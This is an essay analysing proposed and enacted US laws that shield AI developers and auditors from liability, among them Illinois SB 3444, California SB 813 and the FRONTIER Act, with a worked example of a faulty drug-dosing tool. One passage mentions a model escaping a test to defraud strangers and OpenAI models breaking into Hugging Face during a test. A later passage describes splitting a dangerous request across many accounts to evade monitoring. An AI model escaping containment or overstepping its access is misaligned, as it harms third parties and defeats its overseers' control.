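PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes OpenAI's support for SB 3444 as a change of approach, since the company had mostly resisted restrictive bills. The bill missed several committee deadlines, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July the governor instead signed SB 315, which requires outside audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly supported SB 315, according to the California Assembly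 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Illinois may therefore not have needed to offer immunity to get large developers to accept audits.

### Immunity for passing an audit

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a market in private regulators. The government would authorise several private bodies, each with its own technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A frontier developer could choose one of them or none. If the body confirmed that the developer met a "heightened standard of care", people harmed by a user's misuse of the developer's models couldn't sue it in tort, the branch of law that covers wrongful injury.

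The private bodies would compete on cost, standards and methods, and the scheme itself would compete with ordinary law, because developers could choose not to join. Brundage and colleagues mention a related idea, often called a regulatory market, in which the government sets the acceptable level of risk and private institutions find efficient ways to stay below it. The government's limit restricts what the private bodies can compete on. If they also set the limit, the easiest way for them to win customers would be to allow more risk.

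Ball's main argument for the shield is that AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and the victims of a phone fraud can't sue the phone company. Courts usually ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and Ball argues that almost any misuse of a general intelligence is foreseeable, so a developer could end up paying for much of what goes wrong in society. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot may write the fraudster's script, which a phone company doesn't do, and the chatbot's developer can train it to refuse.

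Ball also argues that lawsuits are an unreliable way to help victims. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half of the compensation awarded reaches the victims, compared with about 85% in the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. This is a good argument for replacing lawsuits with a compensation fund, but a liability shield alone does not compensate victims.

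The shield would cover only misuse by customers. Ball writes that if a model escaped from an OpenAI test and began defrauding strangers on the internet, the company probably should face liability. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Ball's argument would not have excused the company. The proposal also doesn't change consumer protection or civil rights laws, so it wouldn't help OpenAI against the Texas attorney general's current lawsuit.

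Ball recognises that private regulators and industry could start a "race to the bottom", and includes safeguards against it alongside government oversight. California's SB 813, a bill built on the same bargain, gives a detailed example of such safeguards. Its sponsor was Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow and which hoped to become one of the certifiers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the original version, under which the attorney general would have approved certifiers for three years at a time after examining their staff, methods and independence. He could have withdrawn approval if a certifier

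- misled him in its plan, or systematically failed to follow it;
- lost its independence from the AI industry;
- let its methods become obsolete;
- certified a product that went on to cause significant harm.

The last ground gives a certifier a reason to be strict. But the committee found several weaknesses in the bill. Certifiers would have audited their own independence. The attorney general would have had to approve at least one certifier and couldn't have changed its plan. The only penalty for a bad certifier would have been losing its approval, which would have come too late for the victim because the defence depended on whether the product had a certificate on the day of the injury.

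The original shield was much broader than Ball's. It covered all personal injury and property damage except intentional harm, and it protected both the developer and the companies that used a certified product. The committee imagined a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't recover damages from that company or the developer. The committee added that companies would have a reason not to examine the software they bought, because what they learned might make a later injury look intentional.

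Business groups also opposed the bill despite its liability shield, evidently partly because they didn't know what developers would have to do to earn it. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and TechNet, a trade association, preferred existing standards bodies.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. The presumption was still in the bill that May, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), but the final law doesn't include it. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text that the governor signed on 9 September 2026. If somebody sues over harm from AI, an audit that followed one of the law's standards is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of"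 the case.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, had argued in 2025 that courts could already take such an audit into account. California's rules are therefore now roughly what the bill's opponents thought they already were. Nobody has to hire a certifier, and the state has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as one. Until then, a developer gains little by volunteering, except perhaps goodwill.

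### One injury under three rules

Suppose a company sells doctors an AI tool that suggests drug doses. For some patients with kidney disease, the tool suggests twice the safe dose. In April a doctor follows one of these suggestions, and the patient suffers $4 million of harm. The table compares this case under ordinary negligence law, under the RISE Act if the company has published everything it must, and under the presumption in the amended SB 813 if the tool has a certificate.

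| What the company did | Ordinary negligence | RISE Act | Presumption of due care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tested the tool on kidney patients | The patient can argue that a careful company would have | Immune, since it discovered nothing and had nothing to update | The patient needs evidence of carelessness, probably from an expert |
| Found the fault in January and hid it | The patient has a strong case, perhaps with punitive damages | No immunity, if a warning would have prevented the injury | The January report rebuts the presumption |
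| Found the fault in January, warned doctors within 30 days, and left the repair until June | The jury decides whether the warning was enough | Immune, unless the delay was reckless | The January report helps the patient, but the jury still has to decide about the warning |

The RISE Act is rightly harsh on the company that hid the fault, but much too lenient on the company that never tested. A patient harmed by the untested product is also the least likely to get compensation from anyone. If the doctor ignored a warning, the doctor's insurer will probably pay. But if nobody knew of the fault, the doctor may have acted reasonably, and then the patient gets nothing.

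Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tool has the fault, a test costs $0.2 million, a repair costs $0.3 million, and an injured patient has a 50% chance of winning in court. If the company doesn't test, it expects to pay 20% × 50% × $4 million, or $0.40 million. If it tests and makes any necessary repair, it pays $0.26 million on average, so under ordinary negligence law it would test.

With complete immunity, the company pays nothing if it doesn't test, while testing would cost it $0.26 million. It therefore stops testing, even though patients then lose an average of $0.80 million. Under the presumption, the company keeps testing as long as patients have at least about a one in three chance of winning.

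The presumption would probably have reduced the patient's chances of winning only slightly. In an ordinary negligence case, the patient already has to prove that the company was careless. Under the amended SB 813, any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could overcome it. The presumption might have helped developers get weak cases dismissed early, but it would have done little to protect a company whose own files showed it knew of a danger.

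A certifier could restore the incentive to test by refusing to certify any tool that hadn't been tested on kidney patients, since the company would need the certificate to keep its immunity. But suppose the tool also gives dangerous doses to patients who take two particular drugs together, and the certifier hasn't thought to require a test for that. Negligence law would give the company a financial reason to look for the fault, if a careful company would have found it, but immunity removes that reason. The California committee called this arrangement a "check-the-box" approach to safety.

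A voluntary scheme with easy standards may also attract careless developers more than careful ones, because careless developers gain much more from immunity. A careful developer with few lawsuits to fear might not bother paying the fee.

### Shielding the auditors

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that it provided a liability shield for independent verification organisations. He is right about the shield, but he calls the organisations "state-licensed", when the draft had a federal centre in the Commerce Department license them. The official *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Trahan's office, mentions no immunity for developers and says the draft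 wouldn't override common law remedies, which include negligence claims.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that followed in July, kept the verifiers' immunity. The immunity appears in the bill's text but not in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). After a catastrophe, the bill would allow claims against a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A verifier that had followed its legal obligations couldn't be guilty of wilful misconduct. If a cyberattack destroyed $1 billion of property and killed nobody, the owners couldn't sue the verifier even if it had deliberately lied about the model.

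US HB9925 would not give developers a liability shield for publishing reports or passing an audit. The bill would override only certain state AI rules and preserve generally applicable laws, so an injured person could still sue the developer for negligence. LegiScan lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

There is a reasonable case for protecting auditors from liability. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have far less money than developers, and that their possible liability may be out of proportion to their fees. An auditor paid $2 million for an assessment would need 500 such fees to cover a $1 billion claim. A sensible auditor might therefore refuse to assess the most dangerous models, which most need an outside check.

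Brundage and colleagues also worry that a developer might sue an auditor over an honest report that hurts the developer's sales or share price. The FRONTIER Act's immunity probably wouldn't cover such a suit, because it applies only to losses connected with a catastrophe that has happened. It therefore gives more protection to a verifier that misses a danger than to one that reports it. Congress could fix this by also protecting auditors from developers' claims over good-faith reports.

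They also warn against a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the auditor has to pay for harm that the audit should have caught. The FRONTIER Act avoids this on paper by leaving the developer liable, but a gap could still appear if the damage exceeded what the developer and its insurers could pay.

### Are developers' shields worth the price?

Supporters mostly argue that shields make liability more predictable. A developer deciding today how to test a model can't know what a jury will consider reasonable in 2029, and according to the RISE Act's findings, this uncertainty holds back useful products. Ball recalls that in the 1980s makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment found insurance unaffordable or unavailable because nobody could predict what courts would award. This is a serious problem, but a clear public standard would reduce it even without immunity, because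 a developer that had met the standard could show a jury what it did and why.

Another argument for a shield is that one set of rules is better than fifty. Representative Scott Peters, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, supports the FRONTIER Act because it would set uniform national standards. But the bill tries to create those standards by overriding state rules, without giving developers immunity, so a shield isn't necessary for uniformity.

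Supporters also say that a voluntary scheme has to offer companies an incentive to take part. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described the original SB 813 as setting voluntary standards and making developers that met them eligible for legal protection. The argument is sound where a legislature can't or won't make audits compulsory, but where one already has, as in Illinois, a liability shield would reward companies for doing what they must do anyway.

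Critics object first that injured people would bear losses that somebody else caused. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute gave the example of an armed drone with certified software that accidentally shoots down an airliner. Under the original SB 813, the families couldn't have recovered anything from the developer. The coalition would rather regulate AI like other dangerous products than reward companies for cooperating.

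The critics' other main worry is that certifiers will compete by being lenient. Fathom considers a competitive market of verifiers an advantage of the FRONTIER Act, and competition might well make audits cheaper and better. But plants in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors, and the auditors falsified readings to help many of them. California's new law forbids fees that depend on the result of an assessment, but a developer that dislikes the result can still hire a different auditor the next year.

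Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors, which they say would make almost everyone worse off. Ball and a member of Fathom are among the paper's many authors, although it says that authorship doesn't mean agreement with every claim. SB 3444 would have gone further than their example because it didn't require an audit.

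They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even best practice couldn't plausibly have prevented. For example, a criminal might split a dangerous request into fifty innocent-looking questions and ask them from ten accounts. The developer uses the best known monitoring methods but misses the pattern. Making it pay damages wouldn't improve its monitoring, because it has no better method to adopt.

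That developer would probably win an ordinary negligence case anyway, so the shield would mainly spare it several years of legal fees. Even this saving is uncertain, because a court would still have to decide whether best practice could have stopped the criminal, which is nearly the same question a jury would decide in a negligence case. The developer would save much more if the court had to accept an auditor's opinion on that point, but then the victim's claim would depend on an auditor the developer chose.

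A legislature could make private lawsuits discourage candour less by limiting punitive damages and leaving compensation alone. If the dosing company found the fault, warned doctors at once and repaired it promptly, it wouldn't face punitive damages based on its own test report. A patient injured before the repair could still recover the full $4 million if the company had been careless. A company that never tested, or that found the fault and left it until June, would get no protection.
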